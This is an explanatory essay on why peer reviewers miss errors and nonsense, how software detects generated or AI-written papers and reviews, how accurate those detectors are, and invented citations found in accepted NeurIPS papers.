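All of these trials concern medicine, and most are more than twenty years old. Reviewers did worse in a more recent experiment at a major machine learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report this result in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, citing a survey of peer review research by their co-author Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University.

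Shah described the experiment in a 2025 talk at Johns Hopkins University. His team had planted errors in three papers, one blatant, one less obvious and one extremely subtle. According to Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, 54 of 79 reviewers made no comment on the part of the paper that contained the blatant error, 19 thought that part was sound, and one wrote "this looks really fishy". These numbers add up to 74, so five reviewers are unaccounted for.

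The 54 silent reviewers may have skipped the faulty part, or they may have read it and noticed nothing. Of the 20 reviewers known to have judged it, 19 (95%) wrongly approved it. The surviving reviews of generated papers include no clear case of a reader who was fooled, but here there may be as many as 19, at a leading conference, with an error that its designers considered blatant. Some of the 19 may have called the part sound after only a quick look. The error was also a single flaw in an otherwise meaningful paper, so the result does not show that the same reviewers would have approved a SCIgen paper.

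### Bohannon's sting

Trials with planted errors test only the reviewers, but an editor can ignore a good review or accept a paper without asking for one. John Bohannon, a journalist and biologist, tested the whole process for *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in *Science* in 2013. He wrote a template like "molecule X from lichen species Y inhibits the growth of cancer cell Z" and had a program fill in the blanks, producing hundreds of slightly different papers with invented authors and the same scientific faults. He sent them to 304 open-access journals that charge authors a fee.

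Unlike SCIgen's output, each paper had a clear meaning, but its evidence contradicted its conclusion. According to the caption of the first graph, the drug's effect grew with the dose, but the graph showed the same modest effect at every dose across a 100,000-fold range of concentrations. In the methods section, Bohannon's imaginary researchers dissolved the drug in a liquid containing a lot of alcohol but gave none to the untreated cells used for comparison, so the alcohol alone could have explained the result.

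By the time Bohannon published, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The remaining 49 had not decided or seemed defunct. He saw signs of some review at 106 of the 255 journals that reached a decision, and about 70% of those 106 accepted the paper. Most of their comments were about layout, formatting and language. Only 36 of the 304 submissions (12%) drew comments recognising any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those 36 anyway.

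The acceptances therefore have at least three different causes. Roughly half of the 157 came from journals that showed no sign of having reviewed the paper. In 16 cases a reviewer found a scientific fault and the editor overruled the review, much as happened with the first Mathgen paper. In the remaining cases, nearly 60, somebody apparently looked at the paper but commented only on its surface features or said nothing specific. These reviewers may have been fooled by the paper's appearance, but a reviewer who corrects a paper's formatting has not necessarily tried to understand it.

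Critics of the sting, including Michael Eisen, a co-founder of the open-access publisher PLOS, objected that Bohannon had not sent the paper to any subscription journals. Without that comparison, his results cannot show that open access or author fees lead to worse review, though many people read them that way. The objection is correct, but it doesn't change the number of journals that accepted the paper. Bohannon had also drawn many of the journals from a list of suspected predatory publishers compiled by the librarian Jeffrey Beall. Of the publishers that completed the process, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in the Directory of Open Access Journals, which was meant to include only respectable ones. The overall acceptance rate of 62% therefore depends heavily on how many journals came from each list.

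### Do readers blame themselves?

Stan Kelly-Bootle's 2005 column about SCIgen suggested that such failures happen because readers who meet an incoherent passage in a specialised paper tend to blame their own ignorance. Specialised papers are full of sentences that most educated people can't follow, so not understanding one is weak evidence that it's nonsense. A reader who admits to being confused also risks turning out to be the only one.

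In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson tested whether people rate research higher when its abstract contains a meaningless equation. The 200 participants had postgraduate degrees and some experience of reading research reports. Each saw the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two, with an equation from an unrelated paper that made no sense in its new context. He varied which abstract got the equation, so a difference in quality between the original papers could not explain higher ratings. Participants tended to rate the research higher when its abstract contained the equation, except for those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

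This pattern fits Kelly-Bootle's suggestion, since the people impressed by the equation were those least able to tell whether it belonged there. It also fits a simpler explanation, that readers take mathematics as a sign of rigour and never try to understand it. Eriksson did not ask whether anyone had felt ignorant, and the quality ratings alone can't separate the two explanations. The task also differed from peer review, because participants judged abstracts, which are much shorter than papers, and did not have to approve anything.

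An earlier experiment with a different kind of padding found the same split between outsiders and experts. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with or without an irrelevant remark about the brain. The remark made bad explanations more satisfying to people with no training and to students in a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) confirmed that superfluous neuroscience makes explanations more appealing. The general effect therefore has support beyond Eriksson's study, though his particular result about equations has been tested less.

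The best-known study of nonsense itself is *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015) by Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues. They took sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" from websites that combine fashionable words at random, much like SCIgen but one sentence at a time. In the first of four studies, about 280 undergraduates rated ten such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), and the average was 2.6. People who did better on tests of analytical thinking gave lower ratings. In later studies, participants rated the random sentences above ordinary factual statements and below well-known motivational quotations, so they were not marking everything as profound.

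It is unclear how far this carries over to reviewers. The question the students answered assumed that the sentences might mean something, and a rating of 2.6 is hardly an endorsement. Craig Dalton (2016) objected in a commentary that a reader can find real meaning in a sentence even if nobody put it there. A reader may well do that with a sentence about wholeness, but not with a running time or a theorem.

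In *Individual Differences in Receptivity to Scientific Bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) tested something closer to SCIgen's papers. They wrote nonsensical statements using scientific vocabulary and asked people how true they were. Across three studies with 1,948 participants, people who were more receptive to pseudo-profound sentences were also more receptive to the scientific nonsense. People who believed strongly in science tended to rate the scientific nonsense as truer, though this link was weaker among those who knew more science. Respecting a field without knowing much about it therefore seems to make a reader easier to fool, which is roughly what Kelly-Bootle had in mind.

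### Or do they trust the author and save time?

Reviewers may miss errors because they see their job as judging whether a paper is interesting and new, take its facts on trust, and have no time to do more. This is a rival to the jargon explanation because it doesn't require reviewers to be confused or impressed.

The rules of peer review encourage some of this. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, observe that every publication system is built on the assumption that the author has already checked the work and reviewers take a second look. ICML, the machine learning conference where Kim and colleagues ran their experiment, expects reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices, where authors in the field often put their full proofs. Makkuni attributes the result of Shah's experiment largely to pressure and lack of time.

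If reviewers leave the details to authors, published papers should contain plenty of small mistakes that nobody planted. *To Err Is Human* (2025) suggests that they do. It ran an AI checker over 2,500 published papers from two machine learning conferences and one journal. The checker flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper on average and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. More than half were in mathematics or formulas. Some of the flags will be false alarms, and many of the real mistakes are trivial, but the checker found a potentially substantive one in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. The reviewers who passed these papers worked in the same field and had little reason to be awed by the notation.

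### Findings that separate the two accounts

Many of the results fit both explanations. A reviewer who says nothing about a faulty passage may have felt out of their depth or may just have trusted it, so the 54 silent reviewers in Shah's experiment do not help us choose between the two. Cases where only one explanation could apply are more useful.

The BMJ papers gave reviewers little reason to feel ignorant. Schroter and colleagues chose trials about medical records and communication because these subjects concern every branch of medicine, and they called the papers "straightforward". Reviewers still found fewer than three of nine major errors on average, which Kelly-Bootle's explanation can hardly account for.

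The same trial contains direct evidence that trust in a paper's origin affected how reviewers read it. Some reviewers searched the literature and found that the test papers came from published articles. A few of them assumed that the papers must therefore be good, while others guessed that somebody had tampered with them and looked harder. This kind of trust does not seem to depend on the authors' names. Godlee and colleagues found that reviewers who could not see the names reported no more errors and were, if anything, less inclined to reject the paper.

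Lack of time only partly explains why reviewers miss errors. In the BMJ trial, trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and the others 109, a difference that was not significant, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Both averages are well below the five hours or more that reviewers report in surveys, so more time might have helped. But the trained reviewers found about one more major error in much the same time, so the others also missed errors because they didn't know what to look for or didn't think that finding errors was their job.

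Neither account easily explains the results of Cole and colleagues (2015), who asked 260 readers, from medical students to professors, to search the tables and figures of a published clinical trial for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true. The readers did not have to judge novelty, and being asked to look for discrepancies gave them reason to distrust the paper. They missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies, and most found none. Those who spent longer found more, but the correlation was weak. An editorial summarised in NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites this result and the BMJ trial as reasons to think that peer review may give false reassurance. A simpler reading is that comparing every number in a paper with every other number is hard, even for suspicious readers who have no jargon to contend with.

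Trust and the difficulty of checking therefore explain most of what competent reviewers miss in their own field. Kelly-Bootle's explanation is best supported where readers lack the training to judge, as in the experiments by Eriksson and by Weisberg and colleagues, in which the effect disappeared among people with relevant expertise. Even there, the ratings could have other explanations. The referee of the first Mathgen paper, for example, blamed the author for failing to explain the notation rather than keeping quiet about it.

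A direct test would put the same error into two versions of a paper, one in plain language and one in dense technical prose, and send both to specialists and to people from neighbouring fields. It would also need to ask reviewers how well they understood the faulty passage. If Kelly-Bootle is right, the outsiders should miss the error more often in the technical version, say they did not fully follow the passage, and recommend acceptance anyway. If reviewers simply trust authors, both groups should miss the error about equally often in either version.

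## How do the detectors of generated papers work, and what do they detect?

Editors can scan papers with software when they can't count on reviewers to read them. Such software found most of the known SCIgen papers, and the best current detectors of AI-written text almost never flag text written without any AI help. But these programs estimate where a text came from and don't check whether it makes sense.

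### Intertextual distance

Cyril Labbé found the SCIgen papers in IEEE's and Springer's catalogues with the help of intertextual distance, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the word counts of two texts differ. Let $F_{iA}$ and $F_{iB}$ be the number of times word $i$ occurs in texts A and B, and let $N_A$ and $N_B$ be the lengths of the texts in words. For texts of equal length, the distance is

$$D(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i |F_{iA}-F_{iB}|}{N_A+N_B}$$

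where the sum runs over every word that occurs in either text. Here is an example with two ten-word texts:

| Word | Count in A | Count in B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| cache | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| data | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The distance is 10/20, or 0.5. The texts have five of their ten words in common ("the" four times and "model" once), so the distance is the fraction of words that differ. If one text is longer, the method first scales its counts down to the length of the other, so doubling every count in text B would leave the distance at 0.5.

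The formula ignores word order, so shuffling all the words of a paper would make it unreadable but leave its distance from the original at 0.

According to *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature* by Labbé, Labbé and Portet, the distance between two texts depends most on their genre, then on their authors, subjects and periods. An unusually small distance between two computer science papers therefore suggests that they share an author and a topic. Likewise, SCIgen papers are close to one another because the same few thousand rules produce all of them.

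### Sorting papers into groups

A clustering program groups texts by the distances between them. Labbé (2019), in *Analyse automatique d’articles scientifiques*, works through an example with four texts. Texts A and B are the closest, at 0.2 apart, so the program joins them first. It then averages the distances from A and B to each remaining text, which gives 0.35 for C and 0.55 for D. C and D are 0.3 apart, closer than either is to the first pair, so the program joins them next. The two pairs are 0.45 apart on average, and the program joins them last.

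Labbé and his co-authors applied this procedure to 12 SCIgen papers, 12 real computer science papers and the output of several other generators. The SCIgen papers formed a group of their own, at an average distance of 0.62 from the real ones. This is well outside the normal range for texts by different authors in the same genre and period. The papers also differed in other ways that a program can count:

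| | SCIgen | Real computer science papers |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words per 10,000 | 1,539 | 2,178 |
| Mean sentence length in words | 13.7 | 17.3 |
| Half of the text is in sentences longer than | 16.7 words | 23.1 words |

SCIgen draws its words from fixed lists, so it uses only about three-quarters as many different words as researchers do. It builds its sentences from a limited set of templates, and most are close to average length, while real authors mix short sentences with quite long ones. Twelve papers are a small sample of a whole field, but the method also worked in practice on the papers that publishers withdrew in 2014.

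A reviewer would hardly notice any of these differences, because people don't count distinct words as they read.

### Grammar text and Markov text

Labbé and colleagues also tested an older kind of generator, the Markov chain, which picks each word based on the one or two words before it. A programmer builds one by counting how often each word follows others in a collection of real texts. In Tony Blair's speeches, for instance, "majority of" occurs 246 times and "people" comes next in 69 of them, so a chain built on these speeches would follow "majority of" with "people" 28% of the time.

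The chain in the experiment used Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses from 2009 to 2013. It produced text that anyone can recognize as gibberish after a line or two, such as "half of jobs will send tens of it more transparent to vote no". But the clustering program grouped both of the chain's texts with Obama's real addresses, because the chain takes its words from those addresses in roughly the same proportions. A second family of measures, which also compares sequences of words, failed to separate the chain's texts from the real addresses too.

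SCIgen's sentences are grammatical, so an inattentive reader may see nothing wrong, but their limited vocabulary makes them easy for a program to detect.

The experiment supports only part of this contrast. Labbé and colleagues did not ask readers to compare the two kinds of text, so the claim about readers rests on their own judgment and on the record of accepted papers. They also had only two Markov texts, and compared them with the speeches that had supplied the words, which is about the hardest case for this kind of detector. But the formula alone shows that a text with the right word counts will pass, whatever it means, because the detector recognises the word patterns of a known generator and doesn't test for meaning. Labbé and colleagues call this an obvious limitation of all such procedures, including their own.

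A program and an attentive reader would together catch both kinds of nonsense. But language models now routinely produce text with correct grammar and a natural vocabulary, which would get past the program and might also get past a hurried reader.

### SciDetect and arXiv's filter

After learning in 2014 that it had published SCIgen papers, Springer paid for a PhD student in Labbé's group to develop a detector. It released the detector, SciDetect, as open-source software in March 2015, according to *SciDetect discovers fake scientific papers* (2015). In Labbé's version of the rule, the program computes the distance from a new paper to every fake in a stored collection and flags the paper as generated by SCIgen if the smallest distance is below a threshold. Labbé puts the risk of error below 1 in 100,000.

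Springer described SciDetect as "fail-safe" checking, but that can be true only for generators whose output is in the collection, such as Mathgen and a physics version of SCIgen. Springer also said that users could quickly adapt SciDetect to new generators, but someone must first obtain samples of their output. Labbé notes that SciDetect does nothing about groups of authors who review each other's papers, companies that write papers for sale, or people who buy a place on an author list.

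arXiv, the free repository where researchers post papers without peer review, has its own filter. It looks only at stop words, common words such as "the" and "of" that say little about a paper's subject. Their frequencies depend on how an author builds sentences, which is presumably why SCIgen's limited stock of frames stands out. Labbé reported in 2019 that arXiv's computer science section contained no SCIgen papers. If so, a repository with no peer review had kept out the kind of paper that IEEE and Springer sold as peer-reviewed, though pranksters and people padding their CVs may also have had less reason to submit to it.

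### Searching for phrases

Computing a distance requires the full text of every paper, and many papers are behind paywalls. Searching for a phrase is easier. SCIgen fills in the placeholders in its sentence templates but leaves the other words unchanged, so phrases such as "would agree that, had it not been for" recur across its papers. Cabanac and Labbé searched for this fixed wording in 2021 with a precision of 83.6%, so about one hit in six was a false alarm and someone had to check the hits by hand. The search's recall can't be calculated because nobody knows how many SCIgen papers have been published.

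Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener (2021) extends this approach to other kinds of suspect text. It scans about 130 million publications every week. Most of the papers it flags for their wording, rather than their references, contain "tortured phrases", established terms that paraphrasing software has turned into nonsense. Someone who copies another person's text can run it through such software to keep a plagiarism checker from finding a match. The software replaces words with synonyms even when they belong to a fixed term, so breast cancer becomes "bosom peril". *Problematic Paper Screener* (Cabanac, 2025) also gives "kidney disappointment" for kidney failure and "lactose bigotry" for lactose intolerance.

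*Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* (Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues) reports that the Screener's list has more than 7,000 suspect expressions. A single match might only be a clumsy translation, so the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page lists a paper only if it contains at least five of the expressions or one obvious one, such as "sign to clamor" (signal to noise). Only 3% of the papers with any match meet this condition. This greatly reduces recall, which seems reasonable for a public list that could damage an author's reputation.

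By January 2025 the Problematic Paper Screener had found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases. By 21 September 2026 it listed 26,346 papers from 50 publishers, which had retracted 9,327 (35%) of them. Its *Retraction Rate of the Tortured Articles* gives the figures for each publisher, and six of the larger publishers are shown here.

| Publisher | Flagged | Retracted | Share retracted |
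|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 8,815 | 4,050 | 46% |
| Springer Nature | 5,515 | 1,404 | 25% |
| Elsevier | 2,965 | 1,315 | 44% |
| Taylor & Francis | 1,450 | 109 | 8% |
| AIP Publishing | 980 | 12 | 1% |
| Hindawi | 857 | 759 | 89% |

Some publishers mark a paper as retracted on their own website but don't update the shared database that the Screener uses, so a few of the lowest retraction rates may be underestimates. The retraction rate doesn't measure the detector's precision, because a publisher may not have looked at the flagged papers yet. Retractions often come in batches. IEEE retracted all 418 flagged papers from a single 2024 conference. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reported that IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 papers from three conference proceedings in October 2026. One paper described "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably meaning smart grids and smart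 homes.

Readers can easily notice these phrases, unlike SCIgen's word counts. A cancer specialist can see that "bosom peril" is wrong without consulting a list. When a paper with five such phrases has passed review, most likely nobody who knew the field read it carefully. But some reviewers may have noticed the odd wording and blamed it on an author writing in a second language.

### What gives a language model away

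Language models don't write from fixed templates and are unlikely to call breast cancer "bosom peril", so detectors of their text rely on subtler statistical differences from human writing, such as how predictable the text is.

A language model gives each word in a text a probability $p$ based on the words before it. The word's surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their surprises are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits, or 1.5 on average. Perplexity is 2 raised to this average, here $2^{1.5}$ or about 2.8, as if each word had been chosen from about 2.8 equally likely options. If the probabilities are instead 1/2, 1/64, 1/4 and 1/8, the average is 3 bits and the perplexity is 8. Language models favour likely words, so their text tends to have a lower perplexity than a person's.

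The research group Epoch AI describes the signals behind three commercial detectors. GPTZero uses perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, and "burstiness", which is how much that surprise varies across the text. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, models trained on large collections of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. Pangram's developers report that they push its false alarms towards zero by repeatedly retraining it on human texts it had misclassified, a method called "hard-negative mining".

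A general-purpose language model can now detect AI-written text without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on whether a person or an AI had written a text and who had come up with its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right for 27% of 860 sampled documents, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, did so for 91%. On a larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon found 97% of the fully AI-written texts, as many as Pangram 4.1 did. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts, while Pangram flagged none. One co-author works at Pangram Labs, but the result hardly favours the company, since it suggests that customers could use a general-purpose model instead.

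A detector that guesses whether a person or an AI system came up with the ideas does much more than count words, but it still doesn't measure whether the ideas are good. If it works as intended, it will flag a correct proof by an AI system and pass a worthless one by a person. That may suit a journal that bans AI writing. But people who supervise an AI system already know that it wrote the output, so this kind of detector doesn't help them.

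### Error rates in independent tests

Error rates are now very low for plain cases. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages in six genres, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching passages by four language models. For each detector and genre, they chose the threshold that worked best on these same passages, which somewhat inflates the measured accuracy. Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of the detectors at their default settings. It used 495 human passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT, and had three models write on similar topics, either from a short prompt or in imitation of five passages by one of the authors.

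| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas: human text flagged, by genre | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 2.2% |
| Jabarian and Imas: AI text missed, by genre and model | 0% to 2% | 0% to 7% | 0% to 4.5% |
| Epoch AI: human text flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Epoch AI: AI text from a short prompt missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Epoch AI: AI text in an author's style missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |

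Free detectors can be much worse. In Jabarian and Imas's test, an older open-source classifier wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of the human-written passages, depending on the genre.

The last row of the table matters most for journals, because the misses were concentrated in scientific writing. Each of the three detectors missed about a quarter or more of the scientific imitations, and Pangram missed 48% of those written by Gemini. Producing an imitation took only a prompt with five samples of the author's work.

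### New models bring back an old limitation

SciDetect works only for generators whose output is in its collection, and detectors of language-model text have a milder form of the same problem. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts that a general science journal had published before ChatGPT. They trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts.

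Detectors trained on a version's own rewrites caught nearly all of that version's rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions. But they caught only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. Nakajima and Mizuno measured the difference in vocabulary with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, much like intertextual distance, compares word frequencies on a scale from 0 to 1. Across all pairs of versions, detectors trained on one version tended to work less well on the other the more their vocabularies differed (rank correlation −0.85). This correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary is the cause, but it fits what Labbé and colleagues found with much simpler generators.

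An editor could run a separate detector for every version and flag a paper if any of them responds. In the experiment, this caught at least 98.6% of each version's rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts. If the 23 detectors had made their mistakes independently, they would have flagged $1-0.99^{23}$, or 21%, of the human abstracts. The actual share was lower because they often flagged the same ones.

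By contrast, Pangram, which NeurIPS and at least one journal use for screening, had few false positives in the same study but many misses. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, and the share of AI rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Epoch AI had tested the same version of Pangram and found no misses on plain AI text, probably because its models wrote passages of about 500 words from scratch, while the models in the other study rewrote short abstracts whose content came from people.

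### When a person writes and a model polishes

Many conferences let reviewers use a language model to improve the wording of a review, but not to write it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can tell these two uses apart. It starts with 3,499 human reviews from 2013 to 2017. Language models then wrote reviews of the same papers from scratch, expanded a human reviewer's main points into full reviews, or polished human reviews without seeing the paper. Some versions were also reworded to evade detection, bringing the collection to 50,156 reviews.

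Of the five detectors, Pangram and GPTZero did best. On the harder part of the collection, which used newer models and more varied prompts, they labelled 98.3% and 95.8% of the fully AI-written reviews as "AI". Pangram flagged none of the untouched human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%. But they labelled 3.1% and 3.4% of the polished reviews as "AI", although those reviewers would have broken no rule. If the detectors' "Mixed" label also counts as an accusation, the shares of polished reviews flagged rise to about 25% for Pangram and 90% for GPTZero. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) similarly reports that GPTZero's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when "Mixed" and low-confidence verdicts were counted.

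Other detectors do worse on polished reviews. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), MELD flagged 39.5% of them as AI, though the model that polished them had kept every point the reviewer made. The detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026), tested on Saha and colleagues' reviews, also often labelled polished reviews as AI, but they flagged none of the untouched ones.

It is debatable whether these are mistakes. A model did choose many of the words in a polished review, and the detectors respond to wording. But the conferences' rules concern who judged the paper, which can't be determined from the wording. In practice, polishing and judging also overlap. Saha and colleagues found that models asked to polish a review sometimes added new points, especially if the user attached the paper or didn't tell the model to preserve the content. Pangram flagged such reviews more often.

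*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in published abstracts. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a model revised the wording of abstracts from that period and from 2023 to 2025, they flagged 38% to 80%, depending on the detector and period. The prompt asked for more than grammar corrections, so the revisions went slightly beyond the polishing that conferences allow. Scores also rose with the share of long and academic words. This could mean that people who write formally are more likely to be falsely accused, but the analysis pooled originals and rewrites, so it may only reflect the words that models prefer.

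Authors can use "humanizer" software to rewrite AI text so that it evades detectors. After Karr and colleagues ran the models' versions through one such program, Pangram and GPTZero flagged fewer than 4% of them. But when Saha and colleagues used the same program on fully AI-written reviews, Pangram still labelled 93% of them "AI" or "Mixed". Whether a humanizer works therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of text and the versions of the software. In Karr and colleagues' test, an author who openly used a model to improve the wording was more likely to be flagged than one who used a humanizer to hide the model's involvement.

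A detector's results are hard to interpret at a real conference because nobody knows which reviews were written with a model. Kim and colleagues report that, under ICML 2026's ban on language models, the detector Pangram estimated that 52.2% of reviews were human-written, but 77.5% of the reviewers who answered a survey said they had used no model. False alarms on reviews written without a model are rare in tests, so they probably explain little of this gap. It seems more likely that some reviewers who used a model didn't admit it or didn't answer the survey.

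### How many accusations would be false?

NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. Suppose that a conference of this size allows polishing and investigates every review that Pangram labels "AI". Suppose also that reviewers polished 30,000 of the reviews, which is an invented figure. At the rates Saha and colleagues measured, the outcome depends on how many reviews are fully AI-written:

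| | 10% fully AI-written | 1% fully AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-written reviews | 7,500 | 750 |
| Correct accusations (98.3% of these) | 7,373 | 737 |
| Polished reviews | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| False accusations (3.1% of these) | 930 | 930 |
| Share of all accusations that are false | 11% | 56% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns, but if cheating is rare, a chair who acted on the label alone would punish more innocent reviewers than guilty ones. The table leaves out any false alarms on the remaining, untouched reviews. Pangram estimates that these occur at a rate of about 1 in 10,000, which would add only about four.

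These rates don't carry over directly to whole papers. In 2026 NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to its position paper track, 18.4% of the total, after Pangram had flagged a large share of the text in each. The organisers also considered what authors had declared about their AI use. Pangram classifies a long text in separate passages, and most of the reviews in Saha and colleagues' study were short enough to count as a single passage. If each of 20 passages in a polished paper had an independent 3% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least half being flagged would be less than one in a billion. But passages by one author are unlikely to be independent. A style that sets off the detector once may set it off throughout the paper, and tests on short reviews can't measure how often this happens.

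## What gets past reviewers now that language models write the text?

A SCIgen paper is meaningless throughout, so a reader will struggle to follow any part of it. Papers written with a language model usually read fluently, stay on topic and mostly make sense. Their faults are in particular places, such as a citation to a paper that doesn't exist or a conclusion that goes further than the experiments support, and the rest may be sound.

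This makes spot checks much less useful. Suppose that a paper has 50 references, two of them invented, and a reviewer looks up five at random. The chance of hitting at least one invented reference is

$$1-\frac{45\times 44}{50\times 49}\approx 19\%$$

If three reviewers each do this independently, the chance rises to 47%. A single reviewer would have to look up 39 of the 50 references to have a 95% chance. In an unaltered SCIgen paper, the program makes up the references too, so looking up one would be enough.

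Polished writing has also lost much of its value as a clue to quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured this in preprints, papers posted online before review. They scored each text's complexity by sentence and word length, and used later publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a rough measure of quality. Among preprints from 2023 to June 2024, the more complex ones were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of a language model, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

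Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak work. But their measures of quality come from reviewers and editors, and these papers did worse on them, so the language can't have hidden the weaknesses very well. Perhaps reviewers noticed the weak work despite the prose, or recognised the style and disliked it. The models used for these preprints are also several generations old.

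### The rat figure and other crude cases

The failures that first drew public attention were much easier to spot. In February 2024 Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology published, and later retracted, an article with an AI-generated picture of a rat with an absurdly large penis and labels such as "dissiliced" and "testtomcels". Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* also describes a search by the news site 404 Media, which found 115 articles on Google Scholar containing the chatbot phrase "As of my last knowledge update". Most came from publishers that charge a fee and publish quickly with little review. Some articles found by searches of this kind contained such phrases because they were about AI models.

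A reader needs no expertise to see that something is wrong with the rat or with a chatbot's remark about its own training. These cases are therefore like the SCIgen papers, and we can learn little from them about what an attentive reader misses.

### One hundred invented citations at NeurIPS

GPTZero, whose detector of AI-written text appeared above, also sells a program that checks references. It searches the web and academic databases for each cited work and flags any that it can't find or that matches only in part. This tests whether the work exists and doesn't depend on identifying who wrote the text. The company ran the program on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, each of which had been read by three to five reviewers. A staff member checked every flag. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists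 100 invented citations in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. They say they found hundreds, so the list is probably a minimum.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by their most obvious fault:

| Fault | Citations |
|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 |
| Partly corrupted: real and false details mixed | 27 |
| Link or identifier belongs to a different paper | 4 |
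| Template left unfilled | 2 |
| Plausible title for a work that doesn't exist | 1 |

One of the wholly invented works is "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", by John Smith and Jane Doe. The citation lists a real IEEE journal, a volume and page numbers, but the journal never published it. A partly corrupted citation credits nine researchers with "A benchmark model for power system stability controls". The nine published a paper together in 2020, but under a different title and in a different venue.

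Most of the 53 papers contained only one or two invented citations, though one contained 13. Ansari takes this to mean that most authors used a model only lightly, to fill gaps. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, thought around half of the papers were mostly AI-written or made heavy use of AI. The number of invented citations doesn't show how much of a paper a model wrote, because a model with access to a search engine could write the whole paper and get nearly every reference right.

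Ansari argues that reviewers missed the citations because each one passes several quick checks, such as having a title that suits the subject, familiar authors or a working link. He reports that all 100 citations combined at least two kinds of fault, but he had assigned each one a primary and a secondary category, so this result follows from his method. There is also no evidence that any reviewer made even the quick checks. Anyone who read through the reference list would have seen that two of the citations give the author as "Firstname Lastname", and that one of these adds "URL or arXiv ID to be updated".

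It seems more likely that nobody checked these references. Yet *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a statement from the conference's board that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, meaning false content made up by a model. The reviewers may still have read the rest of each paper carefully. As in the trials with planted errors, they apparently trusted without checking whatever they regarded as the author's job.

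The data have some weaknesses. They come from a company that profits if conferences worry about invented citations, and according to Tian, ICLR had already hired it to check future submissions. Ansari did all the sorting himself, and some of his inferences are doubtful. He found one invented reference in an earlier preprint and suggested that a language model had learned it from there. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA, so the authors more likely carried the reference over from their own draft. Like the counts of SCIgen papers, the scan covered only accepted papers, so it can't show how often reviewers fail.

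### How much does an invented reference matter?

The NeurIPS board replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper. An author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference. This could well explain many of the 27 partly corrupted citations. It is a weaker explanation for the 66 that Ansari classed as wholly invented, although GPTZero's notes list a similar real article for a few of those too.

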